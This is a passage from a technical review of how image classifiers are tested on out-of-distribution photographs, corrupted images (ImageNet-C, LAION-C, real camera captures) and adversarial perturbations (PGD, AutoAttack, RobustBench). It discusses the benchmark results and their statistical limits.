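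The second experiment is limited because its models are all small, were trained on at most 57 million images, and are far less accurate on photographs than any CLIP model in practical use. The strict filter also discarded over half of LAION as ambiguous, including collages and photographs with drawn elements, and these images might teach a model about both styles. Even so, a tester should treat ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch as in-distribution, or nearly so, for any model trained on unfiltered web images.

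The reason CLIP recognises prints and drawings matters to someone who takes a high score on ImageNet-Sketch as a sign that the model will also work on images that are rare on the web, such as thermal images from a factory. It makes no difference to someone who only wants to sort a museum's prints and drawings.

### Adapting a model during the test

Some methods use the unlabelled test images to adjust a model during testing. Huang and colleagues compared more than 20 of them on CLIP ViT-B/16. The best method raised average accuracy across ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch from 57.2% to 63.0%. It makes many altered copies of each image, keeps those on which the model is most confident, and adjusts the class descriptions to suit them.

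Accuracy on ImageNet's own validation images also rose, from 66.7% to 70.3%, so well over half of the gain was a general improvement. The largest gain was on ImageNet-A, at 10.6 points. The best method differed between test sets, and a few methods made results worse, so a published score for an adapted model is weak evidence of how the same adaptation will perform on another kind of image. Testers comparing two models should adapt both or neither.

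### Multimodal models and undisclosed training data

Most of the leading multimodal models are trained on images that only their developers know, so nobody else can check whether a test set is out-of-distribution. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) therefore use a different definition. They count an object in an image as out-of-distribution if it has little to do with the main scene or appears in an unusual form. They reason that captions mostly describe the main subject in its usual form, so models get little practice with anything else.

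To find such objects, they ran CLIP-type models on labelled public images and looked for objects that the models failed to match to the picture. Objects that several models missed went into a hard group, and those that only some missed went into an easier one. People then checked the selection. The resulting dataset has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions on whether a given object is present, 18,000 of them hard, plus questions that require counting and reasoning.

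Lin, Bai and colleagues tested ten multimodal models, both open and closed, and all of them did markedly worse on inconspicuous or odd-looking objects than on ordinary ones, although the classes are common. Training on an enormous range of pictures has evidently not made the models equally good at recognizing everything in a picture. It is less clear how far distribution shift explains the result, because a half-hidden fork at the edge of a kitchen scene is hard to see whatever a model was trained on, and photographs with such forks may well have been in the training data. It is safer to read the result as a measure of how much difficulty models have with such objects. This is still useful for assessing driver-assistance systems, since the object that matters on the road is often not the main subject of the scene.

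As with CounterAnimal, the selection also favours some models over others. Many multimodal models use an image encoder trained in the same way as CLIP, so they probably share the failures used to select objects for the test.

### The cost of selecting images with one model

ImageNet-A, CounterAnimal and OODBench all use models to choose their images, which can greatly distort comparisons between classifiers. Suppose two classifiers each get 80% of a large pool of photographs right, and half of each one's errors are shared with the other. If a tester keeps only the photographs that the first classifier gets wrong, the first scores 0% and the second scores 50%, even though they are equally accurate on the full pool. Filtering with the second classifier would reverse the scores.

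Because of the same filter, ImageNet-A scores don't show how common the failures are in any population of photographs. ImageNet-A's 80 dragonflies came from a pool of 81,413, and the two ResNet-50s had got about 89% of that pool right or nearly right. A model could therefore score 2% on ImageNet-A and still rarely fail on dragonflies. The images are still useful for finding out what goes wrong. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that classifiers associated hummingbirds with the feeders they drink from, and that the predicted label for a swimming alligator changed between frames to cliff, lynx and fox squirrel.

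Using several unrelated models to choose the images reduces the bias, and leaving those models and their close relatives out of the comparison reduces it further. A tester who builds a set this way should also keep a random sample of the unfiltered pool. A few thousand images in that sample are enough to estimate how often each model fails, and the tester can then use the filtered images to study the ways it fails.

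### Choosing a test set

The right choice depends on what will change when the model goes into use:

- ImageNetV2 suits a check on general accuracy with slightly less typical photographs. The score should be compared with what the line predicts, because nearly every model drops. With only ten images per class, it says almost nothing about single classes.
- ObjectNet is the best match for objects in odd positions, such as those a household robot would meet. It covers 113 ImageNet classes, so the comparison score has to come from the same classes.
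- ImageNet-A is useful for studying failures and for checking that a strong model has overcome the weaknesses of a 2015 network. It should not decide between a ResNet and a model of another type.
- ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch matter if users will submit drawings, toys or artworks. For a model that will only see photographs, a gain on them is no reason to prefer it.

A single average over all five sets would mix these questions, and adding drawings to a model's training data could by itself raise the average by 5 points. Testers should report each score separately, beside the model's accuracy on ImageNet pictures of the same classes. For web-trained models, they should also search the training data for near-copies and pictures of the same style, if the data are public. If not, only photographs taken after the model was trained are certain to have no copies in the training data, though it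 may still include pictures of the same style. A few hundred such photographs from the place where the model will be used can be more informative than any of the five sets.

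## Testing image classifiers on corrupted images

Corruption tests damage the standard test images instead of using new photographs, because new photographs differ from the old ones in many ways at once. A foggy picture of a ship, for example, may also show it from farther away than a clear one.

### The 15 corruptions

The most widely used tests of this kind, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, come from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). ImageNet-C contains 75 corrupted copies of each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, one for each of 15 corruptions at five severities, or 3.75 million images in all. CIFAR-10-C was made the same way from CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images.

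| Group | Corruptions | Causes they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the random arrival of light particles, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a textured window, a moving camera, a rapid approach |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Snowfall, ice on the lens, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting, local stretching, enlarging a small image, file compression |

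Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these 15 corruptions, and to say so if they do, but allow training on other distortions. They supply four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation) for tuning a model before the final test.

ImageNet-C's files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a noisy image is also slightly compressed. Testers who generate the corruptions themselves without compressing the images can get different scores, particularly for fine-grained noise.

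### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, the 2012 competition winner. If E is the top-1 error rate of model f on corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

CE(f, c) = [E(f, c, 1) + … + E(f, c, 5)] / [E(AlexNet, c, 1) + … + E(AlexNet, c, 5)]

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average corruption error over the 15 corruptions. Lower is better, and 100% means as many errors as AlexNet. The following example uses invented error rates for two corruptions.

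| Error rate in % (invented) | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, new model | 28 | 34 | 40 | 48 | 60 | 210 |
| Fog, AlexNet | 55 | 62 | 70 | 78 | 85 | 350 |
| Gaussian noise, new model | 45 | 58 | 73 | 88 | 96 | 360 |
| Gaussian noise, AlexNet | 60 | 70 | 82 | 92 | 96 | 400 |

The new model's corruption error is 210/350 = 60% for fog and 360/400 = 90% for noise. If these were the only corruptions, its mCE would be 75%. The model misclassifies 42% of the images in fog, 72% in noise and 57% overall, so its mCE differs from its plain error rate. Some papers report the plain error rate instead of mCE, so readers have to check which one a table contains.

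A model can lower its mCE just by being more accurate on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative version, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing. Suppose the clean error is 24% for the new model and 44% for AlexNet. The relative corruption error is then (42 − 24)/(70 − 44) = 69% for fog and (72 − 24)/(80 − 44) = 133% for noise. The mean is 101%, so by this measure the new model is no more robust than AlexNet.

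The real results for ResNet-50 were similar, with an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness to corruption had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet, and that most of the apparent gain came from better accuracy. But the relative measure penalizes accurate models when a corruption makes every model fail. In the invented example, both models err on 96% of images at the highest noise level. Compared with clean images, accuracy has dropped 72 points for the new model and 52 for AlexNet, so the new model counts as less robust although the two do equally badly. Larger networks improved on both measures even in 2019, with ResNeXt-101, for instance, reaching an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%.

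### What the average hides

A model with a corruption error of 50% on all 15 corruptions has the same mCE, 50%, as a model with 45% on 14 of them and 120% on motion blur, but the second would be a poor choice for a camera on a delivery robot. Real models show the same pattern. SqueezeNet, a network designed to be small, had an mCE of 104.4%. Its corruption errors were between 97% and 109% except on JPEG compression, where the error was 134%. Small networks often run on devices that compress their images heavily, so their users would most need to know the JPEG error.

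Averaging over severities can hide differences between classifiers too. *CNS-Bench* (2025) compared classifiers at seven levels of ImageNet-C's contrast corruption and found that their ranking changed with the level. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5, the top of the scale, because the damage often obscures the object.

The severity numbers are also not comparable between corruptions. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) applied the ImageNet-C operations to COCO images and measured the change with LPIPS, which uses a neural network's features to estimate how different two pictures look. Identical pictures score zero. Gaussian noise at severity 1 scored 0.329, more than pixelation at severity 4, which scored 0.295. Elastic distortion scored 0.511 at severity 2 but only 0.207 at severity 3, so the higher setting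 changed the images less by this measure. LPIPS does not measure how hard an image is to classify, but these scores are reason enough not to treat "severity 3" as a fixed amount of damage.

For multimodal models, even accuracy on a single corruption can mislead. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on multiple-choice questions with 19 types of image corruption. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy because some wrong answers happened to become right, while the models' probabilities for the options became less reliable. If corruption turns 50 right answers wrong and 60 wrong answers right, the model gains only ten right answers although 110 have changed, so testers should count both kinds of change.

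Robustness results also depend on which corruptions a benchmark includes. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) found that multimodal models are highly sensitive to spatial changes and resampling, which make up only a small part of ImageNet-C.

### When the training resembles the test

Researchers often make models more robust through augmentation, which means randomly altering training images so that a model learns from more varied pictures. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that the rule against training on the 15 test corruptions is not enough to keep the test fair.

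They first trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with different augmentations, none of which was a blur, and tested them on motion blur. One type of augmentation moved or warped copies of an image and laid them over one another, which looks much like blur. Models trained this way did far better than a model trained on clean images. Models trained with colour changes did no better than the clean-image model.

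To measure such similarities, Mintun and colleagues recorded how a transformation t changes the features h in a network's last hidden layer, averaged over a sample of images x:

F(t) = average of [h(t(x)) − h(x)]

They then drew 100,000 random augmentations a from each training scheme and found the one closest to the average effect of the corruption c:

distance = minimum over a of ‖F(a) − average F(c)‖

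Across 512 training schemes built from nine basic image changes, a smaller distance was associated with a lower error. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, with brightness among the exceptions.

The formula uses the closest augmentation because a model can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy training images was nearly zero.

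If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, including sparkles, checkerboards and concentric waves. They set the severities so that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training made about as many errors on them as on ImageNet-C. They named the new set ImageNet-C with a bar over the final letter, written here as "C-bar". The table gives plain error rates for ResNet-50 on both sets.

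| Training method | ImageNet-C | C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment (automatically chosen edits) | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Repainted images | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian (squares of noise) | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix (blends of altered copies) | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

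On ImageNet-C, Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good. On the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian loses most of its advantage, while AugMix keeps more than half of its. Five other models, whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation, show no consistent loss, so the new set is not simply harder.

Ten corruptions are still a small sample. With two of them left out, Patch Gaussian's error is 57.2%, close to the 57.4% for ordinary training. Even DeepAugment with AugMix, which cut the error on one type of noise by 31 points, cut it by only about 2 on "inverse sparkles". Mintun and colleagues suggest treating corruptions like any other small dataset, by developing a method on one group and running the final test on a dissimilar group.

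### Corruptions that web-trained models already know

Scores on ImageNet-C have improved greatly since 2019. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) lists mCEs of 54.3%, 42.8% and 31.4% for the small, base and large versions of DINOv2, a family of models trained on 142 million unlabelled images. *DINOv2* (2023) lists 45.3% for a very large CLIP-type model trained on two billion captioned images. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that DINOv2's successor is more robust to these corruptions than all the models compared with it.

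Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, question what such scores mean. When ImageNet-C appeared, most classifiers were trained on ImageNet's fairly clean photographs, so blurred or compressed pictures were new to them. Web collections contain many such pictures. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M for the names of the corruptions and related ideas, and easily found examples like those in all four ImageNet-C groups. A web-trained model may handle blur well because its training data contain blurred pictures, just as it may recognise sketches because they contain drawings.

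However, a network can acquire this robustness without being trained on the larger collection of web images. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* also describes networks that learned from ImageNet's 1.2 million training images by imitating DINOv2. The large one reached an mCE of 29.9%, slightly better than DINOv2 itself, which had been trained on the larger collection.

### Six artificial distortions

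Li and colleagues built LAION-C, presented at the ICML conference in 2025, from distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with another picture of similar colour.
- Vertical Lines redraws the image as short, bent line segments.
- Glitched shifts parts of the image sideways and separates the colour channels.
- Luminance Checkerboard lightens and darkens alternate squares of a 14 by 14 grid.
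- Geometric Shapes covers the image with 150 to 1,000 circles, stars and other figures.
- Stickers scatters 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs over it.

Each distortion has five levels, set so that at the highest either people or a mid-sized vision transformer could only guess. The researchers grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, and removed images that showed objects from more than one broad class. The full set has 131,040 distorted images, made from 273 images in each broad class.

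To check that these images are less familiar than ImageNet-C's, Li and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance. It compares the average features of two image collections, and how those features vary together:

distance = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ is the mean and Σ the covariance of the CLIP features. Two collections with the same mean and covariance have a distance of zero. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

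This supports the claim that LAION-C is less typical of web images, but does not show that the distortions are absent from them. Photo mosaics and glitch art exist online. A few thousand of them among hundreds of millions of images would hardly affect the average, but a model might still learn from them, as Mintun and colleagues' result on rare training examples suggests.

A low score would be weak evidence of poor robustness if the distortions had destroyed the objects. To check this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H, a large vision transformer, on about 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, so most of the images still contain enough information to identify the class. The exceptions are the highest levels of Mosaic and especially Stickers, where the fine-tuned model classified about one image in seven correctly.

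### Comparing the models with people

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, and tested the multimodal models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a sample of the images. They also ran 11,400 laboratory trials with 19 people. In each trial, a person saw an image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five levels.

| Distortion | ViT-H | ViT-H after retraining | Average person | Best person | Best model |
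|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |

The "best model" column leaves out the retrained ViT-H. The best single model overall was EVA-G, a very large vision transformer, at 67.5%. The best people averaged 55.2%, GPT-4o 54.1%, Gemini 50.2% and the average person 47.0%. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%.

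Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best people. On the first three distortions, the results support only the claim that they match. Each person classified about 300 images per distortion, which gives a margin of error of five to six points, so none of those three gaps is clearly more than chance. Each person also worked on only two of the six distortions, so the best person's average of 55.2% combines the results of different people.

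The models' lead on the other three distortions is far too large to be chance, but it does not always mean that they recognize the object better. Stickers cover 66% of the object at the lowest level and 92% at the highest, and Li and colleagues think that the models then use the visible background as a shortcut. The checkerboard is better evidence of an advantage because it leaves the object in view.

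The models' mistakes also differ from people's. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency, κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and an observed agreement of 65% gives a κ of 0.3. Between models and people, κ was mostly between 0.15 and 0.45, much as in studies of older models. A model as accurate as people may therefore still fail on images that anyone would find easy.

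LAION-C is good evidence that the progress on ImageNet-C reflects more than familiarity with its corruptions. If the newer models had only learned to cope with blur and compression, they should have done little better than ResNet-50 on glitches and checkerboards. Models also rank similarly on the two tests. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, so about 83% of pairs were in the same order on both.

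### Cameras, weather and transmission faults

LAION-C includes distortions that cameras don't produce, such as photo mosaics, so a good score on it is indirect evidence of robustness to ordinary camera faults. Photographs from real cameras provide better evidence. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them with different light and camera settings. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 images with real noise, blur and poor exposure.

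Web-trained models did well here too. ResNet-50 scored 86.3% on the original pictures but averaged 50.2% across 27 combinations of manual settings, with the lights on and off, a loss of 36 points. The largest DINOv2 model lost 15 points, falling from 94.7% to 79.6%.

Augmentation designed for digital corruptions did not bring the same gains on real captures. When Baek and colleagues added DeepAugment and AugMix to a ResNet-50's training, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 51.7% to 57.4%, but accuracy on the real captures fell from 50.4% to 49.1%. Adding real captures to a basic training set instead raised accuracy on real captures from 49.6% to 55.8%. A published ResNet-50 with the same two augmentations scored 11 points above the plain network on the real captures, but Baek and colleagues list it as pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection, so the extra data may explain the gain.

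Much depends on the particular corruption, as tests with weather show. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of classifying the whole image, on artificially corrupted street scenes and on real ones from bad weather and night. Average performance on the two kinds of image had a correlation of 0.76, and Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests are a reasonable substitute overall.

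The correlation between performance on artificial and real conditions was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog. It was 0.27 between the brightness corruption and real night scenes, which is unsurprising because that corruption makes pictures lighter. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, with a correlation of 0.68, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to which real conditions it can stand in for.

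Even when the correlation is high, results on artificial conditions can lead to the wrong choice between two particular models. In *GRAPE-Bench* (2026), which tests multimodal models on questions about video, Gemma 4-31B beat Cosmos-Reason2-32B by 3.4 to 7.0 points in four artificial driving conditions but trailed it by 5.2 to 7.4 points on real videos of the same conditions. Someone using the artificial results to choose a model for a car would have picked the one that did worse on real videos. The real videos may also differ in content, so the reversal may not be due to the weather alone.

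*CrowdCC* (2026), a test for models that count people in crowds, makes its artificial rain and snow more realistic by adjusting them until selected image statistics fall within the range of real bad-weather photographs. The paper warns that this does not show whether models would rank in the same order on real photographs.

*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced ImageNet-ES-Diverse, a dataset of printed ImageNet pictures photographed under varied lighting. It also introduced Lens, a method for choosing the camera settings that make a classifier most confident. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (2026), Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues reprinted 20 of the same ImageNet pictures and photographed them in four ways, changing only print size and zoom.

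With automatic exposure, average accuracy was 54% for small prints without zoom and 88% for large prints with zoom. On the released photographs of the same 20 pictures, it was 28%, although differences in lighting and equipment may explain part of that gap. Lens beat automatic exposure by 21 points on the released photographs but was slightly behind it in all four new versions. Twenty pictures is a small sample, but print size and zoom alone changed accuracy by 34 points, so part of a drop on rephotographed images can come from the printing.

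An artificial corruption is more trustworthy the more closely it reproduces the real process. Compression and resizing are software operations, so a tester can produce real damage by running the same program with the same settings as the system in use. Transmission faults can be reproduced by deleting data from a recorded stream. They are worth testing separately, because Becker and colleagues found that camera and system faults caused object detectors to fail abruptly in ways that the usual corruptions represent poorly. Fog is harder to imitate, because it hides distant objects more than near ones and a flat photograph does not record distance. Night scenes have different light sources and shadows as well as less light. Testers therefore need real photographs of fog and night scenes.

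The fairest comparison uses the same objects under good and bad conditions, with the camera in the same place. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) tests 44 models this way, using 1,000 images that have both digitally corrupted and rephotographed versions. With 1,000 images, an accuracy near 70% has a margin of error of about 3 points, which is small enough to detect the drops of 15 points or more in Baek and colleagues' results but too large to rank two models that differ by one point.

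## Testing image classifiers against adversarial changes

In a corruption test, every classifier gets images with the same noise or blur. But someone who wants to get a banned picture past a filter can try small changes until one fools that filter. To measure how well a classifier withstands such attacks, a tester has to look for the most damaging change to each image.

### Worst cases and pixel limits

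Accuracy on the standard test set gives almost no information about how a classifier handles adversarial changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255, for a total of 3,072 values. If each value may move up or down by at most 8, there are up to 17^3072 versions of the image, a number with 3,780 digits, and the test set contains only one of them. If a classifier were wrong on one version in a billion, testing with random noise would almost never reveal an error, but an attacker would still have an enormous number of errors to choose from.

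A classifier can be accurate on corrupted images and still fail on adversarial ones. CARD-Deck once led a public ranking for accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured its accuracy at 96.5% on the standard test set, 83.5% on corrupted and newly collected images, and 1.0% under the worst changes they could find within the limit of 8.

That last figure is a robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly whatever change an attacker makes within a stated limit ε:

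robust accuracy = share of images x for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ with all |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Tests usually let an attacker change each colour value by at most 8/255 of its scale for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, or about 3% and 1.6%. These are called ℓ∞ limits. ImageNet's limit is lower, but an attacker has far more values to adjust, because a typical classifier takes in about 150,000 per ImageNet picture. Some CIFAR-10 tests instead use an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, which caps the square root of the summed squared changes, with each colour value measured from 0 to 1. An attacker can use the whole limit to change a single colour value by half the scale, or to change every value by about 2.3 steps out of 255.

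### How a search finds damaging changes

Nobody can check every version of an image, so testers use the model's own calculations to guide the search. The loss is a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the correct label, and its gradient shows, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. In the standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), the tester starts with a small random change and repeats one step:

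δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L(f(x + δ), y)), −ε, ε)

At each step, every colour value moves by a fixed amount α in the direction that increases the loss, and clipping brings any value that has passed the limit back to it. With a limit of 8 and an α of 2, a red value that is 120 in the original image might start at 123 and move to 125, 127 and then 128, where it stays unless the gradient changes direction.

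The main defence, adversarial training, uses the same search to attack training images and then trains the model on the attacked versions. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a ten-step search makes each round of training take nine times as much computation.

Finding an error proves that the model can fail on that image, but a search may miss errors that exist. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and the weaker the search, the larger the overestimate.

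Some defences make the search fail without making the model more robust, a problem known as gradient masking. For example, a defence might round colour values before the model classifies the image. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. An attacker who leaves out the rounding when calculating the gradient can still find a change that fools the model. Overconfident models cause a similar problem, because their loss can be so close to zero that the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

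In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a set of four searches with fixed settings, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model gets it right after all four:

- A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size increases the loss on the correct label.
- A second version pushes the image towards particular wrong classes, with a loss that still works on overconfident models.
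- A search called FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- Square Attack uses no gradients, so masking them does not stop it. It changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that help.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) report in *RobustBench* that re-testing more than 50 models with AutoAttack lowered almost all of the robust accuracies that researchers had published for their own defences. *Auto-ART* (2026) notes overestimates of more than 10 percentage points. The errors are much smaller for models with ordinary adversarial training, for which Bartoldson and colleagues cite a difference of about one point between a 40-step PGD search and AutoAttack.

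RobustBench is a public ranking of models that Croce and colleagues built on AutoAttack. AutoAttack's fixed searches cannot suit every defence, so RobustBench restricts the kinds of model it accepts. AutoAttack also flags results that look too good, and the organisers invite other researchers to try adaptive attacks, which exploit the design of a specific defence. These attacks take too long to develop to serve as the standard test, but a successful one shows that a model's ranked score is too high.

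### The best scores and their cost

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. In July 2026, the newest model on the list was from 2024.

| Dataset and limit | Best clean accuracy of an ordinary model | Clean accuracy of the most robust model | Its robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit 8 | 99.5 | 93.6 | 75.28 |
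| ImageNet-1k, limit 4 | 91.0 | 78.8 | 62.12 |

Clean accuracy is accuracy on the unaltered test images. Both robust models use a method from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which is applied after adversarial training and damps small variations in a network's internal signals. On CIFAR-10, it beat the previous record, set by Bartoldson and colleagues, by 1.6 points.

Two models outside the ranking do as well or better. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a robust accuracy of 74.97% on CIFAR-10, within sampling error of the leader's, and a clean accuracy of 95.76%. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a robust accuracy of 71.0% for AdvXL, a billion-parameter model trained on more than a billion web images. That result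 comes from running AutoAttack on 5,000 images, which gives a margin of error of about 1.3 points, so AdvXL's 9-point lead over the ranked model is too large to be explained by sampling error.

The leading CIFAR-10 models all need far more data than CIFAR-10 contains. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller network on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images alone and got a clean accuracy of 77.2% and a robust accuracy, under 40-step PGD, of 56.9%. With nine computer-generated images for every real one, clean accuracy rose to 94.4% and robust accuracy to 73.8%. If two training methods use different generated images, a difference of a few points in accuracy may have little to do with the methods.

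Robust models are usually less accurate on clean images than ordinary models. The leaders in the table are 5.9 and 12.2 points below the best ordinary models. Part of that gap comes from using different networks, so Bunzel also compared each robust model with an ordinarily trained network of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models were 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet.

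Whether that is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose attackers alter a share q of the inputs and an ordinary model fails on all of them. On CIFAR-10, the robust model gets more answers right overall only if

93.6(1 − q) + 75.28q > 99.5(1 − q)

which requires q to be above 7%. With the ImageNet figures, q has to be above 16%. Few systems face attacks that often, but one banned image that gets past a filter may do more harm than many ordinary mistakes, so the operator has to weigh the cost of each kind of error as well as its frequency.

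### Altered images that people also misread

An adversarial input should leave the correct answer unchanged, but a limit of 8 on the change to each pixel value does not guarantee this for images of 32 by 32 pixels. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model, and asked three people and GPT-4 to label the altered versions. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four were right, or if one person was right and confident. They found 727 invalid images, some of which no longer showed anything recognisable. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the model, because the attack had in effect changed the image to show an object of another class.

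If people classified all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be about 90%. The researchers also trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data, and from the trend in the results they predicted that robust accuracy would also level off near 90%. Reaching that level with existing methods would take about 10^30 calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. Leaving out the invalid images raises their model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, so these images explain only a small part of its errors.

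All three people were on the research team, so the 90% is a rough figure. They did 25% better on the unaltered versions of the same images, so low resolution alone does not explain their mistakes. The share of invalid images also depends on the model being attacked. Most meaningless changes don't affect a robust model's predictions, so a successful attack has to change what the object looks like. Attacks on an ordinary model seldom need to do this, so invalid images do not explain a robust accuracy of 1%.

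When an attack changes an image of a horse into a convincing image of a dog, standard scoring still counts "horse" as the correct answer, so it rewards a model for missing the change. Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, cites research in which training for adversarial robustness made classifiers less sensitive to real changes of class.

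It is still unclear how often this happens with ImageNet's larger pictures, but ImageNet's labels cause a different problem. Volkov and colleagues found that a third of the validation images have several valid labels. If a picture labelled "desk" also shows a computer mouse, an attack that changes the answer from "desk" to "mouse" counts as a success even though the new answer is correct. Mistaking a whippet for another of the 120 dog breeds also counts as much as mistaking it for a container ship. A tester who cares mainly about serious mistakes should run a second search that counts only answers outside the image's broad group, which for a whippet means any answer that is not a dog.

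### Changes that pixel limits leave out

Small limits on how much each pixel may change exclude most of the changes that images undergo in use. Brightening a photograph by 10 steps on the 0–255 scale exceeds the CIFAR-10 limit at almost every pixel, and a slight movement of the camera exceeds it along every sharp edge. A printed patch stuck on an object also exceeds the limit.

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai et al., 2023) tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack, including warped shapes and altered colours, at 20 strengths each. Defences had improved on average, but against the worst of the 180 attacks every model did worse than random guessing. This worst-case measure is severe, because one very strong attack is enough to give a model a low score.

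In September 2025, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues dropped the limit in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They tested 36 classifiers, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, with six groups of changes: random shifts in colour and brightness, two families of semi-transparent geometric patterns, cut-out objects on artificial backgrounds, the corruptions of ImageNet-C and the artworks of ImageNet-R. For each change they measured the attack success rate, the share of correct answers that became wrong. ImageNet-R has no unaltered originals, so they estimated its rate from the difference in accuracy.

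The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest average rate, 10.3%, after training on 142 million images. Two SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images nearly matched it, while a ResNet-50 was close to 50%. Across all 36 models, the fitted line was

attack success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(training images)

so ten times as much data went with a fall of about 3 points. But models trained on more data also tend to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues included both factors in one formula, the effect of ten times as much data shrank to 0.46 points, compared with 12.5 points for a network ten times as large.

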